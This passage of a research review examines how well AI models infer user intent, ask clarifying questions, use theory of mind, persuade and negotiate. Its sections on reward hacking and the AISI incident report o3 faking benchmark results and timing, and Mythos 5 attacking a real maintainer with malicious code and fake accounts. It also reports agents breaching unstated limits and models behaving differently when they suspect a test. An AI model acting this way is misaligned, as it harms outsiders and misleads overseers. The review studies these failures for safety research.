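At the first submission, the models lost between 53 and 67 percentage points. The all-or-nothing rule makes this loss look larger than it would with credit for each requirement. With partial instructions, the models met 42% to 69% of the requirements, half to three quarters of what they met with full instructions. In the literal condition, they met only 26% to 50%. So these models infer much of what the instructions leave out when told to, but rarely all of it.

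Feedback helped, but after four submissions success was still 16 to 47 points lower than with full instructions and a single submission. When the user reported a problem, the agents met the underlying requirement at the next submission in 45% of cases and at the one after that in 15%. In the other 40%, they met it in neither submission. The same model usually met that requirement when the full instructions stated it, so programming skill was not the main obstacle.

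The hard part is inferring a general rule from one symptom. In one task, the user reports that a program left a network connection open after it finished reading. The rule is that the program must close the connection whenever reading stops, whether it fini​shed, failed or was abandoned halfway. An agent that fixes only the reported case will leave the connection open in the other two.

Liu and colleagues also required three of the models to investigate and write a plan before editing anything. GPT-5.6-Luna completed as many tasks as before, while Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash completed two or three fewer. Such small falls could be due to chance, but there was no sign of a benefit. The agents often stopped exploring too early and then carried out an incomplete plan.

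### Whether stronger models keep more

The models that did best with full instructions also tended to keep a larger share of their success when instructions were incomplete, as we would expect if intent inference rose with technical skill. The rank correlation is about 0.7 across the eight models. But most of this pattern comes from the three models that did worst with full instructions, all from OpenAI, and there is no clear relationship among the other five. The way OpenAI trained the GPT-5.6 models could therefore explain the result as well as technical skill does.

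Xiaomi's two MiMo models perform almost equally with full instructions, but with partial instructions the Pro version kept 35% of its success and the Flash version 23%. Equal technical skill evidently doesn't guarantee equal skill at inferring requirements. However, the two models differ by only six tasks out of 64 when instructions are partial, and GPT-5.6-Luna's 3.1% is only two tasks.

TiGanEval also has not yet covered successive generations of a model, so it cannot show whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Liu and colleagues did not test any Claude model as an agent, although they used Claude Opus 5 to draft the tasks.

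### Misunderstanding the user or not investigating the project

An agent can fail these tasks without misunderstanding anyone. Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts with partial instructions and gave each one a main cause. In 72 of them, the agent mishandled evidence that was available to it:

| What the agent did | Failures |
|---|---|
| Replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own | 25 |
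| Ran a test that showed the problem, but never fixed it | 21 |
| Fixed the reported case but not the rule behind it | 11 |
| Followed the user's mistaken belief despite contrary records | 10 |
| Never ran the test that would have settled the question | 5 |

Twenty-four of the remaining 28 ended in a breakdown, such as the agent repeating the same action, and in the other 4 it broke something that had worked.

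Only the ten cases in which the agent adopted the user's mistaken belief look clearly like failures of theory of mind. Most of the others look like poor investigation or a failure to follow through. On Marek's task, GPT-5.6-Sol met two requirements at its first submission, fixed one symptom of a deeper problem, and later submitted unchanged work twice. Kimi-K3 met three requirements at the start because it had found two unstated ones in the records. The difference probably came more from how carefully each model read the records than from how well it understood Marek.

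The two skills are hard to separate completely because an agent has more reason to search the records if it suspects the user's account is incomplete. TiGanEval tests intent inference well, but it is weak evidence about how well models understand minds.

The models also did relatively better on software tasks, where running the program often reveals an unmet requirement. With partial instructions, they achieved 56% to 81% of their full-instruction score on these tasks but only 30% to 66% on the research tasks. In research, a badly chosen control group doesn't produce an error message, so the agent has to notice the problem by reading. We would expect this gap if training with automatic checks had taught models to rely on them. But the research tasks were also much harder with full instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

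### How realistic the gap is

The simulated user is not a serious problem for the main result. The opening message is fixed and the user gives no feedback before the first submission, so the simulation affects that submission only if the agent asks a question. It matters more for the later rounds. Liu and colleagues regenerated 30 of the user's messages five times each and judged 96% of the new versions faithful to what the user had observed. But real users may explain only part of what they think, or mention new requirements as they occur to them.

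A more important question is whether an agent could have inferred the missing requirements. Human reviewers checked that the project contained enough evidence for each one, and two models eventually met all five on Marek's task. However, the study has no human baseline. If experienced programmers also missed most of the unstated requirements, the results would reflect the difficulty of the tasks more than a particular weakness of models.

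The size of the gap also partly reflects how Liu and colleagues built the benchmark. They ran each draft task with full and partial instructions and investigated the tasks where the two gave similar results. The resulting tasks are useful for comparing models, but a loss of 53 to 67 points does not estimate how much users lose in everyday work.

The type of missing information matters. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, using four agent programs, on the same 48 tasks with complete and incomplete instructions. When the goal was vague or missing, the completion rate fell by 57 percentage points. When the limits on what the agent was allowed to do were vague or missing, completion fell by only 2 points, but compliance with those limits fell by 73. The agents completed tasks while doing things that the complete instructions prohibited, such as opening certain files.

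Not all of these failures show bad judgement. Agents that paused to ask about a missing goal got no reply, so asking a sensible question could count as not completing the task. Some of the missing limits may also have been impossible to guess. Even so, the finding matters for safety because the problem would barely show up in ordinary measures of task completion.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found something similar in tasks that involve managing live computer systems. When an instruction didn't make clear which system the user meant, agents often acted on the wrong one. Cues about how much damage an action could do only weakly affected their behaviour.

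### When the user knows the answer

Unlike the shop's owner, users often know exactly what is missing but haven't mentioned it. An agent then has to notice the gap, ask about it and use the answer.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that each of these steps can fail separately. The researchers replaced the descriptions of the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified with vague summaries. A simulated user had the original description and could answer questions. When the researchers required the agents to ask, most benefited considerably. Claude Sonnet 3.5 recovered about 80% of the success rate it had with full descriptions, and its successor, Sonnet 4, recovered 89%.

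The agents often didn't ask questions when asking was optional. The researchers gave them a mixture of full and vague descriptions and told them they could ask if anything was unclear. Sonnet 4 asked no questions on 44% of the vague ones. Qwen 3 Coder, an open-weight model about as good as Sonnet 4 at the original repairs, never asked at all, even when told that asking was critical to success. This is one of the clearest cases of two models with similar technical skill behaving very differently towards the user.

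To ask good questions, a model also needs some idea of what the user knows. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied which questions a person reporting a software fault could realistically answer. Users can usually say which web address appears in an error message, but not which part of the error-handling code failed. The researchers trained a small model to ask relevant questions that users could answer. An agent using this model's questions succeeded as often as one using GPT-5's, with an average of 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1. Judging what a user can answer is a modest, practical use of theory of mind, and the study shows that it can be trained.

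Models do well when instructions are obviously incomplete from the start. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) removed goals or technical conditions from 750 short programming problems, or replaced precise terms with vague ones. In a single reply, the best model's questions covered 87% of the points that needed clarifying, and Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from 2024, covered 86%. The models differed mainly in efficiency. Over a longer conversation, the most efficient model needed an average of 1.5 turns to clarify each missing condition, and Qwen2.5-Coder needed 2.4. But every problem in the benchmark needs clarifying, so it doesn't test whether a model knows when not to ask.

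*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks in which the gaps are much harder to spot. It has 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries, each with three to five gaps. Most gaps become apparent only once the agent is working. For example, in one task the agent has to write a query that counts "quick" pit stops in motor racing, but nothing in the database defines "quick". The agent cannot work out the definition, so it has to ask a simulated human.

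The benchmark scores the agent's questions as well as its finished work. *Precision* is the share of questions that address a real gap, *recall* is the share of gaps that the agent asks about, and the two combine into one score:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that finds 80% of the gaps by asking fifty questions, only 8% of them relevant, gets a score of just 14.5%.

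When given all the information, the four models in the original study solved 67% to 91% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of task. When they had to decide what to ask, they solved 5% to 39% of the database tasks and 1% to 9% of the software tasks. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked for 61% of the missing information when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the written request.

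The study gives another example of models with similar technical skill but different help-seeking ability. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex both had a hacking time horizon of about three hours in the Lyptus study, but Opus 4.6 solves 38% of the tasks in the benchmark's current ranking and GPT-5.3 Codex solves 4%.

### Progress between model generations

The ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page covers enough successive models to show a trend. A model counts as solving a task if at least one of its three attempts is correct. The margin of error is about 3 to 6 percentage points.

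| OpenAI model | Success | Anthropic model | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 4% | Claude Opus 4.6 | 38% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10% | Claude Opus 4.7 | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40% | Claude Opus 4.8 | 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32% | Claude Opus 5 | 57% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65% | Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% |

Meta's Muse Wonder scores highest at 80%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77%. Progress has been fast but uneven. Three successive Opus models scored about the same before Opus 5 scored much higher, and GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than GPT-5.5.

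Success rose by 1.84 log-odds from Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to Muse Wonder, which was in the ranking by October. That is about 2.8 a year, compared with 1.76 for software repair on SWE-bench Verified. Allowing three attempts may exaggerate the improvement. If the attempts were independent, success on a single attempt would have risen by about 1.4 log-odds, or 2.1 a year. Either way, this is the strongest evidence so far against the view that every skill involved in understanding users is improving more slowly than technical skill.

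Better programming explains only a small part of this rise. In the original study, Opus 4.6 solved about 80% of the tasks with full information, so its 38% in the ranking is roughly half its full-information score. A model that solved every task with full information, but whose score fell by the same proportion with incomplete instructions, would score about 48%. Muse Wonder scores 80%, which is at least 80% of its full-information score, since that score can't exceed 100%.

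There are still reasons for caution. Two thirds of the tasks are public, so newer models may have seen them in training. The ranking also depends on the set-up, since Opus 4.6 scored only 24% in the original study. And the remaining gap is sizeable. Scale Labs reports that Opus 5 solves 57% of HiL-Bench but 99% of SWE-Bench Pro V2, a later version of the collection that supplied HiL-Bench's software tasks.

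*Ambig-SWE* gives a slower rate for an earlier period. Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4 came out eleven months apart, in June 2024 and May 2025. With the neutral prompt, accuracy in telling vague descriptions from complete ones rose from 60% for Sonnet 3.5 to 74% for Sonnet 4, or about 0.7 log-odds a year. With each model's best prompt, it rose from 84% to 89%, or about 0.5 log-odds a year. This is much weaker evidence than the HiL-Bench ranking because it compares only two models, on a test where guessing would give 50%.

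Developers may have begun to train models to ask clarifying questions. Trinh and colleagues showed that this is possible by rewarding an open-weight model for each question that addressed a real gap in the instructions and penalising it for irrelevant ones. The model asked better questions and completed more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its performance on software tasks, and vice versa. Developers can therefore use automatic marking to train at least this social skill, provided the task's designers know what information they left out.

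It is less clear whether progress on the benchmark has reached ordinary users. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions between developers and coding agents, including the 100 that Liu and colleagues used. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it or pushed back in about half of their prompts. The interruption rate stayed about the same over the study's eight months.

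Agents may have improved even though the rate of pushback held steady, because users were handing over more work. The share of sessions in which agents wrote almost all the code rose from under 20% to over 50%. Users also push back for many reasons besides being misunderstood, and the sample was limited to open-source developers who had chosen to share their sessions. Still, an agent that asks for clarification in 3% of turns leaves users to find most misunderstandings.

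Being better at asking questions may also not make a model better at inferring what a user needs. GLM-5.3-Flash scores higher than Kimi-K3 on HiL-Bench (56% against 43%), but on TiGanEval it kept only 14% of its success, compared with 29% for Kimi-K3. To ask a good question, an agent has to notice that it doesn't know something, but it then relies on the user to supply the intention, which a user like the shop's owner cannot do. The fast progress on HiL-Bench therefore mainly helps users who know what they want, and there is no comparable trend yet for those who are mistaken about what they need.

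## Knowing what people want and acting on it

A model can work out what someone believes or wants and still do something else. On TiGanEval, for example, some agents ran a test that exposed a fault and never repaired it. Bad behaviour is therefore weak evidence of poor understanding, and figures on how often models misbehave can't be used to measure a trend in social understanding.

A model can know what someone wants and still fail them. It may not use what it knows, like a host who knows a guest is vegetarian but absent-mindedly serves steak. Or it may be pursuing something else, such as a high score. Researchers call this second failure a problem of motivation, meaning what training has led the model to pursue, whether or not it has feelings about it.

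### Using what one knows about a person

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested whether models use their knowledge of what a person knows. Their benchmark has 1,147 stories of two sentences each. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions:

- *Mental state*: is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
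- *Behaviour*: will she pay for the crisps or report the mould?
- *Judgement*: Mary paid for the crisps. Was that reasonable?

Mary can't see into the can, so she doesn't know about the mould. She will therefore pay for the can, and it is reasonable for her to do so. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. The stories avoid words such as "thinks" because these words can bias models' answers on false-belief tests.

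The table gives results for the 11 larger models of the 21 tested, roughly in order of release. An updated version of the study added GPT-5.

| Model | Mental state | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5% | 7.6% | 29.1% |
| GPT-4 | 96.6% | 63.0% | 19.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.3% | 64.4% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
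| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| o1 | 98.6% | 58.8% | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4.5 | 97.0% | 67.8% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

The ten smaller models scored 62% to 94% on mental states, 22% to 67% on behaviour and 16% to 55% on judgement.

Many models scored far below 50%, so they were consistently wrong rather than guessing. They often answered as if the character knew what the reader knows. In another story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and alert animal control. When told to think step by step, it reasoned about how dangerous the snake was and gave the same answer.

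The models did much better when Gu and colleagues reminded them of their own answer to the mental-state question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgement. It evidently had the necessary knowledge and hadn't used it, although the reminder also hinted at what the question was about. The other two models tested this way improved greatly on behaviour but stayed below 50% on judgement. The wording may be part of the reason, since "Was that reasonable?" can also be read as asking whether buying mouldy crisps is a good idea.

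There is little sign of steady progress. GPT-5 predicted behaviour about as well as GPT-4, a model more than two years older, and scored about 20 percentage points lower than o1-preview, a model one year older. However, o1-preview also did far better than its direct successor, o1, so its score may reflect that one model more than the trend.

GPT-5 seems to be the latest leading model with published scores for each separate step. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, repeated the test on three small open-weight models. Llama 3.1 8B scored 99.4% on mental states, 28.9% on behaviour and 26.2% on judgement. A reminder raised its behaviour score to 63.2%. Gu and colleagues had reported a judgement score of 54.6% for the same model, so differences in method can apparently change a score by 28 points.

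*Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer model, GPT-5.6-Luna, scored 49.7% overall on 891 of the questions, lower than the 55.2% scored by a 2023 version of GPT-3.5. If a third of the questions were about mental states and GPT-5.6-Luna got nearly all of those right, it would have answered only about a quarter of the others correctly. The gap therefore probably persists in newer models, at least in the smaller ones.

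### Reward hacking

A model gains nothing by misjudging Mary, so SimpleToM can't show whether a model is poorly motivated. *Reward hacking*, which means earning the score without doing the task as intended, is more informative about motivation because the model can score well by doing something the user doesn't want.

Early cases of reward hacking looked like failures of understanding. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the example of an AI trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The AI didn't understand what the objects in the game represented or how people meant the game to be played, so it couldn't have known it was cheating.

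In one of METR's tasks, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Instead, o3 wrote a program that found and returned the answer the scoring software had already calculated, and interfered with the timing so that it seemed to run almost instantly. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

On some other tasks, o3 reliably defended its shortcuts as what the user wanted, so the question didn't automatically prompt a confession. Its answers show that it could recognise the user's wishes when asked, but not that it was considering them while it wrote the program.

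METR also tried telling o3 what it wanted. On one task, it added instructions such as not to cheat and ran each version 20 times. The instructions made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs, so vague instructions can't explain the cheating. When METR described the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs.

How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. METR found that it cheated in 0.7% of runs on METR's general software tasks, but more than 43 times as often on a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of at least 30%. On the research tasks, o3 could see the whole scoring program, which made cheating easier and may have given it the idea. A model's rate of reward hacking is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which tasks were used to measure it.

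METR paid people more for better scores on the same tasks, but knew of only one who had cheated the way the models did. It adds that people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and that a few did so.

### The AISI investigation

A more serious case occurred during a hacking test in July 2026. AISI had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model was deliberately given internet access and ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general releases. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's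 maintainer. AISI (2026) says the incident caused no real-world harm.

During the attack, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as part of the exercise. If it was simply mistaken, better information should have stopped the attack. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction for AISI in a simulation with no internet access.

Agents on long tasks periodically replace the record of their work with a summary. The researchers took Mythos 5's summary from just before the attack and removed wording that described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications indicating or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the model was on the real internet. Starting from each version, they either let the model continue its task or asked it about the situation.

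With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 wrote more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But the clarifications didn't lower the attack rate. Even with all 16, it attacked the maintainer or prepared to attack in all 25 runs.

An explicit prohibition worked much better. When the researchers also told Mythos 5 not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. Telling o3 not to cheat, by contrast, hardly helped. So Mythos 5 usually obeyed an order, but the information that it would harm a real person didn't change what it did. This matters for intent inference because the people an agent might harm often can't give it orders, and its user may not think to forbid the harm.

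Järviniemi and colleagues found the same mismatch in six of the seven models they compared, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which never attacked. But when they asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether an attack would harm a real person, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear mismatch.

Both kinds of failure may have contributed. Only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems, depending on the model. In the rest, the models may have failed to use what they knew, as GPT-4o did with the snake.

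The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave about whether the maintainer was real. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. For example, Mythos 5 treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign of simulation, although many human programmers keep such files. Carelessness doesn't explain this pattern, because random mistakes would sometimes have supported the conclusion that the maintainer was real.

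Mythos 5 also made more of these errors than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of general ability is an unlikely cause. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. They call their evidence for this cause indirect because they don't have details of the training. Anthropic found a similar bias in separate incidents where Claude models disregarded or misread evidence that they were on the real internet.

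If this explanation is right, understanding and motivation are harder to separate than they seem. A model's motivation to finish a task may lead it to misread a situation that it would read correctly if nothing depended on the answer. A test of social understanding in which the model has nothing to gain could then overstate how well the model understands people while working on a task.

### Whether newer models behave better

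Reward hacking doesn't fall consistently with newer models. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking in programming, found that rates fell over time among Anthropic's reasoning models. On ambiguous problems, OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 cheated at a higher rate. The study couldn't rule out that cheating had merely moved to harder tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated unusually often in METR's 2026 tests.

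More recent evidence suggests that task difficulty matters. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) gave coding models 20 hard problems from large software projects, after removing every copy of the answer from the system. Nearly every model went looking for the answer anyway, mostly on the hardest problems. Some of this may have been honest work, because Gui counts searches through installed software as the most serious kind of cheating. One task was to repair a faulty link to a software library, and a programmer would naturally check which libraries were installed.

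Järviniemi and colleagues also compared eight models on 100 simulated hacking exercises. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the exercise.

| OpenAI model | Rate | Anthropic model | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| | | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
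| | | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |

The rate rose with each OpenAI model. Among Anthropic's models, it rose from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 and was close to zero in the three later models. But several of these rates are hard to interpret.

GPT-5.5's zero doesn't show restraint, because its main stated reason for not carrying out an attack was a practical obstacle. The same was true of Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. For the other five models, the stated reason was mostly that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. A weaker model can therefore seem better behaved because it can't complete the attack, and its successor can seem worse because it is more technically skilled. The increase from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra could occur without any change in how well the models understand people.

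The fall among Anthropic's models may partly reflect suspicion that their behaviour was being tested. Mythos 5 considered that possibility in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at recognising such tests. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, might attack less often if it believed the targets were real, since it stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

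### Understanding and motivation

Long before models could discuss anyone's wishes, AI safety researchers warned that a capable system may understand what people want and still not be guided by it, because such understanding is useful whatever the system is pursuing. A fraudster, for example, has to understand a victim at least as well as a carer understands a patient. A more capable system will therefore understand people better, but how it uses that understanding depends on what its training rewarded, and reinforcement learning strengthens any behaviour that earns a high score, including cheating.

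The usual reply is that understanding makes the right motivation easier to train, even though it isn't enough by itself. Nobody could have taught the CoastRunners AI to respect the designers' intentions, because it had no concept of them. A modern language model can already tell many intended solutions from cheats. Developers can reward it for choosing the intended ones, and use one model to check another's work for cheating.

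METR gives reasons to doubt this hope. Cheating annoys customers, so developers already had a commercial reason to get rid of it, yet METR saw it in models from more than one company. Penalising the cheating that a monitor detects can also teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses, as OpenAI found in some cases. But METR also thinks that more training in following people's intentions, across more varied tasks, might solve the problem.

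If the older argument is right, better understanding won't narrow the gap between what models say people want and what the models actually do unless developers also change what training rewards. The gap should be widest on hard tasks, where an honest attempt is most likely to fail and taking a shortcut helps most. If the reply is right, the same training effort should narrow the gap more in models that understand people better, and the improvement should carry over to situations the training didn't cover.

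Models like o3 and Mythos 5 show a gap between knowing what people want and acting on it. This supports the older argument's central claim that understanding doesn't guarantee good behaviour, but it doesn't refute the reply, which is about how hard the gap is to close. Gui found that models mostly searched for answers on the hardest problems, which fits the older argument, although Gui didn't ask the models what users wanted.

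The low attack rates of Anthropic's newest models would support the reply if the models behaved equally well when they didn't suspect a test. If they behaved worse, the result would favour the older argument, because the models would be using their understanding of people to work out what testers want to see. To decide between the two positions, we would also need to know how much training each developer devoted to the problem, which the published tests don't measure.

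## Strategic skills that depend on understanding people

A model that couldn't work out what people believe or want should negotiate poorly and lie unconvincingly. Persuasion, negotiation, deception and multiplayer games therefore test whether social understanding lags behind technical skill, since a serious lag should limit how well models do at them. Good results are harder to interpret than poor ones, because a model may be able to succeed without understanding anyone.

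### What makes a model persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The persuasive effect averaged 9.4 points, measured as the difference in final opinion between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The table shows how much various changes added to this effect.

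| Change | Added effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much pretraining compute | 1.59 |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o by OpenAI | 3.50 |
| Post-training of two open models for persuasion | 2.32 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Personalising the argument | 0.43 |

Post-training mattered more than size. The researchers believe the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o are the same size. The newer one was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5, which is thought to be considerably larger. Ten times the compute added 1.83 points when the researchers gave models of different sizes the same post-training, but 0.32 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, among models that developers had post-trained in their own ways.

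The researchers' own post-training used a second model to predict which of several possible replies would change the listener's mind most. This training raised the persuasive effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The Llama model is far weaker than GPT-4o at programming, so persuasion doesn't depend closely on technical skill. As with asking clarifying questions, developers can train persuasion against an automatic score if they have enough records of how people reacted.

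Model size matters even less when people read a single message instead of having a conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, tested messages from 24 models on 25,982 people and found sharply diminishing returns to size. The larger models' advantage seemed to come just from writing coherently and staying on topic.

### Progress in persuasion over time

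Few studies show how models' persuasiveness has changed over calendar time. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, plots hacking skill against time but persuasion only against training compute. It describes persuasiveness as rising with scale even among models that their developers post-trained, but the 2025 experiments behind its persuasion chart found no reliable rise in that group.

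Those experiments suggest that size alone would add roughly 1.1 points a year if the compute behind the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o added three times as much in under eight months, but this single update may not be typical.

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested how well two sets of models could change Americans' views on immigration and the minimum wage. In August 2025, conversations with models raised support for an immigration policy by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. In a similar earlier study, Claude 3.5 did no better than campaign advertisements. Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive.

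Their two sets of results support this only weakly. Claude Sonnet 4 had an effect of about 19 points in August, and so did Claude Sonnet 4.5 in November. But Grok 4, which was tested both times, fell from about 15 points to 12, so the second experiment may have been harder. Claude's lead over Grok 4 grew from about 4 points to 7, and OpenAI's latest model went from level with Grok 4 to about 4 points ahead. The margins of error are wide, and the experiments were only three months apart.

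Later models don't seem to have become sharply more persuasive either. Experiments published in 2026, with models as recent as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, found effects of roughly 13 to 14 points. A year earlier, Hackenburg and colleagues had estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training they studied would have an effect of 15.9 points. This comparison is loose because the issues and control groups differed, but persuasion has not grown nearly as much as hacking ability.

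Measuring persuasion by how far opinions move may explain part of the difference. That depends on the listener as well as the persuader, and many people won't change their minds much in 15 minutes, whatever they hear. So persuasion scores could level off even while models' understanding of people kept improving.

In comparisons with people, the problem is that study methods changed over time. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) adds studies to its estimate year by year. Studies from 2021 and 2022 tended to find models somewhat less persuasive than people, and by 2025 the overall estimate was close to parity. However, the newer studies more often used conversations and personalised arguments, so the shift may reflect changes in how researchers used the models more than improvements in the models.

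### Persuading with facts or with insight

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The models still changed opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

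The debaters were still 4.1 points behind after coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Without limits, the AI replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers then limited it to human speed and length, the AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive.

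The likely reason is the number of factual claims the AI made, about 37 per conversation without the limits and about 12 with them. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims predicted the effect less well, and listeners mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

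This suggests that models can be very persuasive without much insight into the listener. The small benefit of personalisation in the 2025 experiments supports this, as does the failure of techniques that depend more on the listener. For example, models that recast an argument in terms of the person's own moral values did worse than models told simply to be as persuasive as possible.

On the other hand, a model that understood people very poorly would be unlikely to match champion debaters, even at human speed. But the tie is less impressive than it sounds, because the limited AI still made more than twice as many factual claims as the coached debaters, who averaged about five. Its conversations were also longer, averaging 6.4 turns to the debaters' 4.7.

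Chen and colleagues' results complicate the explanation. Telling models to rely on information made Claude more persuasive but reduced GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. Conversations with more explicit sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. Conversations in which the model suggested a concrete action, such as signing a petition, were much more persuasive, but a model may be more likely to suggest one once the person is already persuaded.

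The advantage over people extends to behaviour. In one of the 2026 experiments, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a professional canvasser. Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence, while the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. The researchers had again told Claude to argue with facts, this time about what a donation achieves.

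Most of the effect on opinions faded for both AI and human persuaders. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' had fallen from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether models can change minds permanently.

### Negotiation

Negotiation seems to require more insight into the other side. If one party cares mostly about price and the other about delivery dates, both can gain from a trade, but only if at least one works out what the other values.

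*PieArena* (Zhu and Cui, 2026) adapted exercises from negotiation courses at an elite business school. A representative leading model matched or outperformed trained business students. This is evidence against a severe lag in social understanding, although the exercises set out each side's interests much more clearly than most real negotiations do.

Neither a good deal nor a bad one proves whether a model understood its negotiating partner. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) examines negotiations over several issues at once and concludes that modelling a partner and carrying out a strategy over many turns are separate abilities. Models showed a similar gap on SimpleToM.

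Evidence on model size is mixed. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) cites earlier studies in which larger models often had more bargaining power. But He, Zhou and Sap (2026) ran a tournament between ten models in *SocialGym*, and stronger models didn't consistently do better at economic games. When players had to divide a pot of tokens, GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of offers that gave it less than half, while the older GPT-4o rejected 78% of such offers.

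Either accepting or refusing a small share can be reasonable. Accepting gives the model more tokens but leaves the opponent further ahead, and the game ranks players by their totals. A negotiation score can therefore depend as much on what a model treats as winning as on how well it understands the other player.

Training can improve negotiation directly, because a program can calculate the value of a deal. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) cites studies from 2024 in which general-purpose models broke basic rules of rational negotiation or lost track of their goals. It also cites two studies from 2026 in which specialised reinforcement learning made models better at one-to-one trade. Negotiation could therefore improve as quickly as coding if developers trained models for it as heavily.

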